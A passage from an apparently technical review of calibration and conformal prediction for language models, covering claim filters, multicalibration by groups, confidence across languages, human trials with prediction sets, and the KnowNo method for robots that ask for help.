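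Rubin-Toles and colleagues found some miscalibration on a second dataset of reasoning problems, for which they had no direct judgments of whole solutions. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense, since biographies have no such structure. Whether one step follows from another also depends on the reader, because a professional mathematician may accept a jump that a student can't follow.

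### Several complete answers instead of one shortened answer

Removing claims doesn't work for a one-line answer, which has nothing to trim. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, instead sample several complete answers and return a set meant to contain at least one correct answer. A second model, the verifier, rates the answers, and a prompt's nonconformity score is the verifier's score for its best-rated correct answer. Conditional calibration sets the threshold, which varies with the prompt's estimated difficulty. An empty set counts as a miss, so the method can't reach its target by returning no answers.

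With Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, five sampled answers per problem and a 95% target, Ye and colleagues found:

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked answers, same number for every problem | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
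| Conditional threshold, set cut after its best answer | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Conditional threshold with a safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

The conditional threshold helped the hardest group much more than a single threshold did. But the simplest method met the overall target with one answer per problem and came within about two points of the others in the worst group. The conformal correction added little to a learned threshold. On trivia questions with an 80% target, a single threshold had 65.1% coverage in the worse of two groups. The conditional threshold with a safety margin had 76.3%, almost exactly the same as the learned threshold without correction. Cutting the set after its best answer reduced overall coverage to 76.2%, below the target.

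### When a model errs too often to certify

How much any filter must hold back depends first on how often the model is wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out this limit for systems that either release a whole output or withhold it. Let μ be the average error before filtering, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of outputs released. If the average error among released outputs is at most α, and the withheld ones have an error of at most 1, then μ ≤ αp + (1−p). Rearranging gives

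share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With an average error of 24% and a target of 10%, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs, no matter how good its confidence scores are or how much calibration data it has. This minimum is zero once the model's error is at or below the target, so it must be recalculated for each new model.

The target is slightly easier to reach under conformal factuality, which counts an empty answer as correct. If μ is the original error rate and α is the permitted one, a system must withhold at least a share μ − α of its answers. About 75% of GPT-4's original biographies contained an error. To reach 80% correctness by withholding whole biographies, a system would have to withhold at least 55% of them under this rule, and 69% under Kotte's. Removing individual claims instead left a shorter text in most cases.

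Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on finding names in text, extracting data in a fixed format, answering questions and classifying inputs. Each of 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target error of at most 20%. The method certifies a configuration if it finds a cut-off at which, with 90% confidence, the error among released outputs is below the target. It certified 51 configurations with the simplest statistical bound and 80 (11%) with the best. Most of the successes were on easy tasks such as data extraction, where the average error was 3%. On the hardest question-answering dataset, the average error was 80%, and the method could not certify any configuration even at a 20% target.

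The certificates that the method issued were reliable. Using the best bound, it issued 409 over five random splits, and the error on test data exceeded the target in only one case. A task that received no certificate might still earn one with better confidence scores or more data, if the system may withhold many outputs.

Calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another was much less successful. The error among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the cut-off after each observed error didn't help at any of seven step sizes. The average error on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect method would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of the outputs to meet the target.

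A stricter monitor, which withholds an output whenever it can't certify the error rate, had no violations in the same 16 transfers. But it must be given the correct answer for every case, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that a system with feedback only on the errors in its released outputs can't guarantee a target error rate under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing.

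## Language-model experiments: confidence scores and claim filters compared

A system can keep the whole text and show a probability for each claim or answer instead of deleting doubtful claims. Language models can supply these probabilities themselves, but the probabilities are often wrong, and the size and direction of the error depend on the question.

### Overconfidence by task and difficulty

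Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. They preregistered their analysis plan. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%.

That average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. They were also overconfident on HaluEval, which asks whether a supplied answer is correct. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. Subtracting nine points from every confidence score would fix the overall average but make the science and reading scores worse.

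These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model predicts the age at death. The model then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

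People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, because confidence that responds only loosely to difficulty falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models, with a correlation between stated and actual probability of 0.94 compared with 0.48.

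### Calibration across languages

Nobody can read a question's difficulty directly off the text, but its language is obvious. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared English with 14 other languages for eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used human-translated multiple-choice questions and measured expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins. Five of the families had these errors:

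| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

The direction of the error also varies by model. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Lowering confidence for every non-English answer would improve Aya's calibration but worsen Llama 3's, so a language correction has to be fitted to each model. Zhou and colleagues found smaller gaps in models with broader multilingual training. They also found that, for most languages other than English, probabilities computed a few layers before the end of the network were better calibrated than the final probabilities.

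### Forming groups from prompts

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to multicalibrate the confidence of language models. Prompts do not come with groups, so the researchers created them in two ways. They sorted the prompts' embeddings into overlapping clusters, and they also had a language model choose which categories from a list apply to each question.

The uncorrected score came from a separate query, in which the model is given a question with a proposed answer and must reply "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The experiments used four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six question-answering datasets.

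The standard iterative algorithm overfitted because some combinations of group and confidence level contained very few cases. Detommaso and colleagues therefore applied each correction to all of a group's scores above or below a cut-off, so that they could estimate it from more cases. They also replaced the constant shift with a fitted curve, and stopped when the squared error on separate validation data no longer fell. Most of the improvement came from the wider score ranges.

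The next table gives calibration errors, as average squared gaps, for four subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The figures are averages over the four models:

| Subject | No correction | One curve for all questions | Standard multicalibration | Revised multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0623 | 0.0070 | 0.0198 | 0.0064 |
| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0096 | 0.0422 | 0.0085 |
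| Security | 0.1492 | 0.0377 | 0.0845 | 0.0237 |
| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0678 | 0.0808 | 0.0643 |

In medicine, the revised algorithm reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 percentage points to 8. A single curve that ignored the groups did almost as well, though the revised algorithm beat it in all 16 subjects, usually by a small margin.

The results for mean squared error were similar. On MMLU it was 0.305 without correction, 0.228 with the single curve and 0.224 with the best group-aware method, so ordinary calibration achieved about 95% of the group-aware method's improvement. The standard multicalibration algorithm had a higher squared error than both ordinary methods on all six datasets. This supports the advice of Hansen and colleagues to try ordinary calibration first.

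### Both methods on the same biographies

Liu and Wu tested multicalibration and group-aware claim filters on the same texts. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each wrote biographies of 8,541 people, with an average of 24 claims per biography for Llama and 35 for Mistral. The groups came from five attributes in Wikidata, a public database:

- the number of properties recorded for the person, a rough measure of how much information is available online
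- the region of the person's nationality
- sex or gender
- whether the person plays a professional sport
- whether the person has an entry in the film database IMDb

Liu and Wu defined groups by single attribute values and pairs of values, then excluded any with less than 5% of the test data, which left 77 overlapping groups.

They started from three different confidence scores for each claim: how many of four additional biographies supported it, the True/False score described above, and the model's own rating from 1 to 5. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits, with 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing. For Llama's biographies and the first score, the squared calibration errors were:

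| Method | Uses groups | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.32291 | 0.42343 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.00875 | 0.07711 |
| Iterative multicalibration | Yes | 0.00038 | 0.01481 |
| Platt scaling | No | 0.00022 | 0.05791 |
| Platt scaling with group terms | Yes | 0.00015 | 0.00628 |

Histogram binning replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. Group-aware Platt scaling adds an adjustment for each group to the usual smooth curve.

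After ordinary Platt scaling, the error in the worst group was about 263 times the error over all claims. The ratio is large partly because the overall error was tiny, equivalent to a typical gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap in the worst group was still a serious 24 points, and the group terms reduced the largest gap in any group to 8 points. The worst group consisted of people from Europe and the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. The five groups that gained most from the correction all contained people with few recorded properties, who probably appeared little in the models' training text.

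The group terms guarantee only multiaccuracy, meaning average confidence matches accuracy in each group. The method still had the lowest worst-group calibration error for both models and all three starting scores. BatchGCP, the additive rule for thresholds, did similarly well in Jung and colleagues' simulation.

### Smaller gains for claim filters

Liu and Wu filtered claims using split conformal prediction and quantile regression, the second of which predicts a cut-off from a biography's claim scores. They ran each method with and without group information, at targets from 50% to 90%. All four filters came close to the target overall, but in some settings the two without group information missed it within groups by an average of up to 10 percentage points.

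Group information lowered the average coverage error across groups for both models and all three scores, though some groups got worse. For Llama's biographies at a 90% target, using the first score, the errors in percentage points were:

| Filter | Five most improved groups, before and after | Five least improved groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 3.3 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
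| Quantile regression | 5.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 |

Liu and Wu consider these gains smaller than those for calibration, where group information sometimes cut the error by a factor of ten. They suggest that group coverage may be a harder problem, or that the filters had too little calibration data. Filters have one calibration case per biography, about 6,800 here, while confidence scores have one per claim, about 165,000 for Llama. In a smaller experiment with 683 people, group information lowered the average calibration error within groups but did not improve the filters' group coverage, which supports the second explanation.

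Part of the contrast comes from the units, because the calibration errors are squared and the coverage errors are not. In the worst group, the squared calibration error falls ninefold, from 0.058 to 0.006, but its square root falls threefold, from 24 to 8 percentage points. Quantile regression achieves the same threefold reduction in coverage error in its most improved groups, from 5.8 to 1.9 points.

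Sampling noise also limits how small the measured coverage errors can become. The smallest groups have about 85 test biographies per split. Even if true coverage were exactly 90%, measured coverage in a group this size would differ from the target by about 2.6 percentage points on average. Much of the remaining error in the smaller groups may therefore be noise.

The quantile regressions were also at a disadvantage because Liu and Wu, to save computation, fitted them with only single attributes but tested them on pairs of attributes as well. As in the earlier example of Spanish medical questions, correct coverage in two groups does not guarantee correct coverage in their intersection.

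Liu and Wu call the group-aware filters "multivalid", but they use the word to mean target coverage within each group. Their iterative filter finds the group with the worst coverage and never checks coverage at individual thresholds. The experiment therefore tests group-conditional coverage, not the stronger property that Jung and colleagues defined.

The stopping rule for the iterative methods also departs from the theory. Liu and Wu found the standard rule, which comes with a proof, too conservative in practice, so they instead ran the corrections on the calibration and test data in parallel and stopped when the calibration data showed no further improvement. This protects less well against overfitting than a separate validation set would, because the same calibration data determine both the corrections and the stopping point. The low errors on test data are encouraging, but the theorems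 do not guarantee them.

### One claim or the whole answer

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores for individual claims would not replace a filter. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a 90% chance that the whole answer is correct, each claim would need a probability of about 99%.

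Errors in one biography are probably not independent, because a model that has confused two people with the same name may get many claims wrong together. Even if the individual claims are calibrated, the share of error-free answers can range from 50%, if no two of the ten claims are ever false together, to 95%, if the claims are always all true or all false.

A guarantee for whole answers is just as ambiguous about single claims. If 90% of ten-claim answers are error-free, the others may contain anywhere from one to ten false claims each, so between 90% and 99% of all claims are true. The guarantee also doesn't show which claims are doubtful. It meets the needs of someone who plans to publish the whole text, but a reader looking up one date needs a probability for that date.

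The two methods also weight the data differently. Calibration gives each claim equal weight, so a biography with 40 claims has twice the influence of one with 20, whereas coverage gives each biography equal weight. A group can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other if its long biographies are more reliable than its short ones.

A filter also hides information that a score would keep. At the 90% target, split conformal prediction reduced Llama's biography of the actor Henry Cavill to the single claim that he was born in Jersey. It deleted true claims, including that he is an actor. Quantile regression with group information kept both claims and seven others. This example favours group information, since the filters kept similar numbers of claims on average with and without it.

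### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues tested groups based on how the model reached its answer, rather than on what the question was about, such as its topic or personal attributes. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, was given the reasoning, but not the correct answer or a separate copy of the question. It answered ten yes/no questions about the reasoning, such as whether the text expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or treats at least two answers as plausible. Each "yes" placed the response in one group, and the groups could overlap.

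Their example from computer security shows what topic groups can miss. The next table covers test responses to which a score multicalibrated by topic gave a confidence of 70% to 80%:

| Reasoning | Responses | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats several answers as plausible | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The score looks well calibrated for the topic because overconfidence in the first row cancels underconfidence in the second. The groups are small, and Fedorova and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, but sampling noise alone cannot explain a gap of 40 points.

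They then compared different lists of groups on four benchmarks, using the same starting score and the same iterative algorithm. The table gives the Brier error, another name for the mean squared error:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All responses as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
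| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier error by 4.5% (PopQA) to 15% (MMLU-Pro). Calibration within topics changed only slightly, in both directions, so the gain came mainly from separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply within each topic.

Reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, compared with a correction without groups. On MMLU, the squared error in the worst topic fell from 0.061 to 0.029, about the same as with topic groups. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, it fell from 0.436 to 0.192 with reasoning groups and to 0.090 with topic groups. The reasoning text seems to reveal some errors that occur across many topics, but it can't always replace information about the topic.

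The method requires only that the written reasoning differ systematically between right and wrong answers, not that it accurately describe how the model computed its answer. Labelling the reasoning with a second model takes extra computation, and labels that need less computation provide part of the benefit. When Fedorova and colleagues used only the length of the reasoning, the frequency of words such as "perhaps" and "however", and topics, the Brier error on MMLU was 0.118.

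Fedorova and colleagues also fitted the correction on one benchmark and applied it to another. With both kinds of groups combined, the correction improved on the uncorrected score in 11 of 12 transfers. In the other, it raised the Brier error from 0.233 to 0.269. That transfer was from PopQA, where the model got 21% of the answers right, to MMLU, where it got 83% right. Reasoning groups alone transferred better than the combination in 11 of the 12 cases, probably because one benchmark's topic list fits another's questions poorly.

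### Small models and automatic fact-checking

All the experiments with group corrections in this section used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to current large systems. The strong results of the reasoning models on LifeEval suggest that newer models may need less correction, and Hansen and colleagues found that multicalibration often adds little to a model that is already well calibrated. But a model can be well calibrated in one group and badly calibrated in others. Llama 3, for example, was well calibrated in English but not in other languages, so each model has to be measured again to find out whether it needs correction.

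The procedures carry over more easily because they need only scores, group labels and correct answers, though access can be an obstacle. Michael and colleagues could not obtain usable token probabilities for GPT-o3 or the DeepSeek models, which rules out the True/False score for those models. Reasoning groups can be used only if the provider reveals the reasoning text.

Label quality matters as much as the choice of model. Fedorova and colleagues compared answers with published answer keys, while Liu and Wu used Llama 2 7B to split the biographies into claims and to help check them against Wikipedia. Liu and Wu cite earlier work in which automatic checks agreed well with human annotators. Even so, the corrected scores predict whether the checker will accept a claim, which may differ from whether the claim is true.

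The difference between the share of claims the checker accepts and the share that are true can vary between groups, even if the checker is equally reliable for each group. Suppose it accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 80% of the claims about famous people are true, it accepts 76% of them (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If 40% of the claims about obscure people are true, it accepts 48%. A score perfectly calibrated to the checker's labels would then be underconfident by four percentage points for famous people and overconfident by eight for obscure ones.

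Guarantees for whole answers are more sensitive to such mistakes by the checker. If it accepts each true claim 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer with five true claims passes only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The calibration data would then make a filter look less reliable than it is, and the filter would delete more text than necessary.

A checker's mistakes may also favour some texts over others. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) examines language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favour answers that are longer, in a particular position or from their own model family. The paper treats each bias as miscalibration within a group and corrects the judge's confidence by multicalibration against human preferences. On five datasets, this reduced errors within groups and made the judges more accurate.

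Judging preferences is a different task from checking facts, so these results do not prove that Llama 2 was too lenient with its own biographies. To test this, people would need to check a sample of claims from each group. With 400 claims from a group, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the eight-point error in the example.

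## Experiments with people who see confidences or prediction sets

When a person makes the final choice, a valid prediction set or a calibrated score helps only if that person decides better with it than without it. Several randomised experiments have tested whether people do, mostly with online volunteers on everyday tasks.

### Conformal sets and fixed-length lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Some got no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the conformal sets' target coverage to the coverage of the three-answer lists, so the two differed only in length and in whether the length varied with the model's uncertainty. Participants saw the coverage rate but not the model's probabilities or its ranking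 of the answers.

There were three tasks, with 50 people per task and condition. The next table gives the effects of conformal sets on accuracy in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average size of conformal sets | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
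| Types of names in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. For the Reddit comments, a gain of 0.4 meant 59.1% correct answers instead of 55.4%. Conformal sets made people significantly faster at classifying names, but not at the other two tasks.

Sets with a single answer helped most. A follow-up on the Reddit comments used conformal sets with the same target coverage but an average of 2.77 answers, and people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer of the sets had just one answer.

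On the comments and the names, participants with conformal sets still scored lower than they would have by always accepting the model's top answer. When a set had several members, it did not show which one was the top answer.

### Sets compared with probabilities

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with predictions that include probabilities. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, one saw the model's top answer with its probability, one saw the top ten with probabilities, and one saw a conformal set without probabilities. Most of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, and the model had not been trained on images altered this way.

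Overall accuracy was 41% without help and 63%, 64% and 66% with the three displays. The differences were larger for particular kinds of image:

| Images | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, easy for the model | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, sets of about 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, sets of about 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

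For the images in the last row, people without help got 52.2% right, so none of the displays improved on showing nothing.

The sets' advantage on hard images probably comes from their contents rather than their format. Among the images the researchers selected, the sets included the right label 90% of the time in both hard categories, while the top ten included it 60% of the time in one and 20% in the other. The alterations had also made the model's probabilities unreliable, and nobody had recalibrated them. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with recalibrated probabilities to future work. No published trial seems to have compared people given prediction sets with people given calibrated probabilities, so the objection that sets do not rank their members still rests on theory.

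Asking users which display they value is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. On average, participants offered to pay between $1.70 and $1.84 to have the same display for another 16 images, although the displays had raised their earnings by less than a dollar. In an earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people trusted sets more than single answers and found them more useful. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment had only 15 people per group, too few to detect a realistic difference in accuracy. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues add that the experimenters picked the images by hand, which invalidates the coverage guarantee.

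Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment in which some people had to choose an answer from the prediction set. Hullman and colleagues report that these people were more accurate than people who could choose any label. Free choice helps when the set omits the right answer, but it also lets people reject a set that contains it. In this experiment, free choice evidently did more harm than good.

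### How people read a coverage rate

Hullman and colleagues note that people sometimes mistake the coverage rate, which is an average, for the probability that the particular set in front of them contains the true answer. They also note that some applied papers call conformal sets "personalized" or "individualized". Researchers make a similar mistake with 95% confidence intervals.

The on-screen wording can encourage this misreading. In the Reddit task, participants read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set. The harm depends on how evenly coverage is spread. For the unaltered images in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, coverage was between 94.6% and 97.8% at every set size they list, so the misreading would have been almost harmless.

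Participants in the first Cresswell trial chose an answer from the conformal set at a rate within about one percentage point of the stated coverage rate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues suggest that variable set sizes may help people see when to trust a set. The match is weak evidence for this, because someone who rejected 8% of the sets at random would also match a coverage rate of 92%.

People also use sets in different ways. In the image-labelling experiment, about 39% of those with sets said they looked through the suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own opinion first and used the set to check it. The coverage guarantee is the same for both groups, but a long set is more work for people who read all of it.

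### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

If accuracy depends on set size, equal coverage may not benefit all groups equally. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this in preregistered trials with 600 people, 200 for each of three tasks:

- identifying a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, with groups based on the person's apparent age (younger, middle, older or unknown)
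- identifying a person's occupation from a short biography, with groups based on gender
- identifying the emotion in a voice recording, with groups based on the speaker's gender

For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four arms. One arm got no help, one saw conformal sets with a single threshold, and one saw Mondrian sets with a separate threshold for each group. The fourth saw "average-size" sets, which contain every answer whose probability exceeds a common cut-off chosen to give a particular average set size. The target coverage was 90% for all the sets.

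The analysis used a logistic regression that accounts for repeated answers by the same person and for the difficulty of each question. For each group, it gives an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without help. Dividing the largest group's odds ratio by the smallest measures how unevenly the benefit is spread, and a value of 1 means that all groups benefit equally. The table shows this value, with the largest difference in average set size between groups in parentheses:

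| Task | Average-size sets | One threshold | Mondrian sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 1.11 (1.10) | 1.26 (0.75) | 1.51 (3.16) |
| Biographies | 1.34 (0.01) | 1.12 (0.03) | 1.33 (0.43) |
| Voices | 1.02 (0.12) | 1.01 (0.07) | 1.28 (0.71) |

In all three tasks, Mondrian sets spread the benefit less evenly than sets with one threshold. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues attribute this to set size. To equalize coverage, Mondrian prediction adds answers to the sets for groups that are hard for the model and removes answers from the sets for easy groups. People do better with short sets, so this change helps the easy groups and hurts the hard ones.

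For photos of younger people, on which the model was most accurate, the odds ratio rose slightly, from 1.34 with one threshold to 1.37 with Mondrian sets. For photos of older people, it fell from 1.08 to 0.91, which means participants did worse than with no help. But only 6.5% of the test photos showed older people, so this figure is based on about 160 answers per arm and is not statistically significant.

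A longer set contains the right answer more often, but people may not pick it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, when people who were shown conformal sets mislabelled an unaltered image, the set contained the right label 60% of the time.

The evidence for unequal benefit is only suggestive. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues present the ratios as descriptive statistics and do not test whether they differ between arms. The ratio can't be below 1, so sampling noise alone raises it. With two equally large groups that benefit equally, 70% correct answers and independent responses, it would average about 1.10 in a trial of this size. The values of 1.28 and 1.33 for Mondrian sets are harder to explain by chance, and the finding is more credible because it appears in three different tasks.

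### Equalising set size instead

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend that designers equalise either the average set size or the share of single-answer sets across groups. They found that the difference in accuracy gains between the most and least improved groups followed the difference in set size, not the difference in coverage.

The average-size sets fit this explanation poorly. For biographies, they were almost the same size for women and men, yet the benefit was as uneven as with Mondrian sets. For photos, their sizes differed more between groups than the sizes of single-threshold sets did, yet the benefit was more even. Without the Mondrian column, the ratios and size differences in the table are almost uncorrelated. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that Mondrian sets can spread benefits unevenly than that equal set sizes would prevent this.

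*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods, using language models in place of people. Mondrian sets again gave less even benefits than a single threshold in the same three tasks, but the effect sizes were very different from those in people. With Mondrian sets, the ratio for voices was 1.79 for language models and 1.28 for people, and the ratio for biographies was 1.08 for language models and 1.33 for people. Across five methods and four datasets, benefits tended to be more even when set sizes were more equal, and less even when coverage was more equal. Liu and colleagues favour a method that clusters answers of similar difficulty and gives each cluster its own threshold, shared by all groups of people. These results help researchers choose methods for a human trial but can't replace one.

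The biography results still give some reason to prefer group coverage. Mondrian sets had odds ratios of 1.91 for women and 1.44 for men, compared with 1.46 and 1.63 for a single threshold. The less-helped group benefited about equally under both methods, and the other group benefited more from Mondrian sets. Someone who cares about the size of the benefit as well as its distribution could reasonably prefer Mondrian sets. This argument fails for photos and voices, where the least-helped group did worse with Mondrian sets. Equal set size is also an imperfect goal, because a designer can reach it by adding useless answers to the sets for easy groups.

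The trials also counted every wrong answer equally. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. For these clinicians, a set that misses such a condition could do far more harm than one that is too long. With a single threshold, coverage in the photo task differed by 11.4 percentage points between age groups, although participants saw the same stated rate for everyone. If coverage differed similarly between groups of patients, the sets would miss more conditions in some groups without doctors knowing.

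*Tilted Mondrian* (2026) therefore tries to reduce other disparities while keeping group coverage as a constraint. Designers of any application where a person makes the decisions would need to measure those decisions in each group, as well as coverage.

### Calibrated confidence in a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested whether calibrating confidence scores on people's own confidence improves their decisions. The experiment had 703 participants and followed their theoretical work on aligned scores, for which accuracy does not fall as the model's or the person's confidence rises.

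In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw an AI's confidence and could revise their guess. They gained a point if their final guess was correct and lost one if it was wrong.

The AI's confidence was calibrated by design, and the researchers varied its alignment by choosing which cards people saw. Suppose the AI's confidence in red is 46%, and that half the 65-card piles with this score contain 24 red cards and half contain 36. The average is 30 red cards, or 46%, so the score is calibrated. In the poorly aligned condition, the game favoured black cards by odds of four to one when dealing from the redder piles, and red cards by the same odds when dealing from the others. Participants would then see about 6 red cards out of 21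 from a pile with 36 and about 13 out of 21 from a pile with 24, so they would be more confident in red when it was less likely.

A second condition used fair samples, and a third exaggerated the true difference between the piles. In a fourth, participants saw cards dealt as in the poorly aligned condition, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence across four levels of participants' own confidence. They did this with data from 302 of the 703 people, who had played beforehand.

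The largest alignment error is the biggest drop in the probability of red when neither confidence falls. It was 20 percentage points in the poorly aligned condition, 6 with fair samples and 10 with exaggerated ones. Multicalibration reduced it from 20 to 12 points and cut the average alignment error by about two thirds. The overall calibration error fell only from 3.6 to 3.3 points, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the improvement.

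The researchers counted a final guess as correct if it matched the majority colour of the pile. Among people whose first guess was wrong, final guesses were correct at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned conditions than in the poorly aligned one. However, the conditions also differed in the cards people saw, so alignment may not account for the whole difference.

The multicalibration experiment is a cleaner test because only the displayed confidence changed. Multicalibration raised the share of right final guesses by about two percentage points. There was very strong evidence that it helped people keep a right first guess, but only weak evidence that it helped them fix a wrong one.

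Even this small gain relied on unusually good calibration data. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez fitted the correction to the true share of red cards in each pile, whereas in most applications only the outcome is visible, which is much noisier. However, they expect more data or finer confidence bins to increase the effect.

The theorem about aligned scores limits how well a rational person can do, but this limit barely differed between the conditions. People's performance differed more, so most of the difference must have another cause. Misleading cards may have made it harder to learn when to rely on the AI.

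In all these experiments, a person weighs a model's advice, whereas a model that defers to a user is weighing a person's objection. A model may easily handle a list of 30 labels that would tire a person, and a user's insistence may sway it more than a number on a screen sways a card player. We therefore can't use the effect sizes measured in people to predict how a model will respond to disagreement.

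## Experiments with models that answer, ask or give way

A system can also use a prediction set without showing it to anyone. It acts when the set contains one option and asks for help when the set contains several. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built this rule into robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

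### Robots that ask

Their method, KnowNo, has four steps.

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the method adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. Split conformal prediction forms a prediction set, using a threshold from 400 scenarios with known right actions.
4. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right action from the set, or stops the robot if the right action is missing.

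If people always pick correctly, the robot chooses a wrong action only when the set leaves out the right one, so with 85% coverage it chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. A task with several steps fails if any step is wrong, so KnowNo scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. This makes the guarantee apply to whole tasks.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned this total so that both methods planned equally well, then counted the requests for help. The language model was PaLM 2:

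| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, 85% | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, 75% | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, 75% | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |

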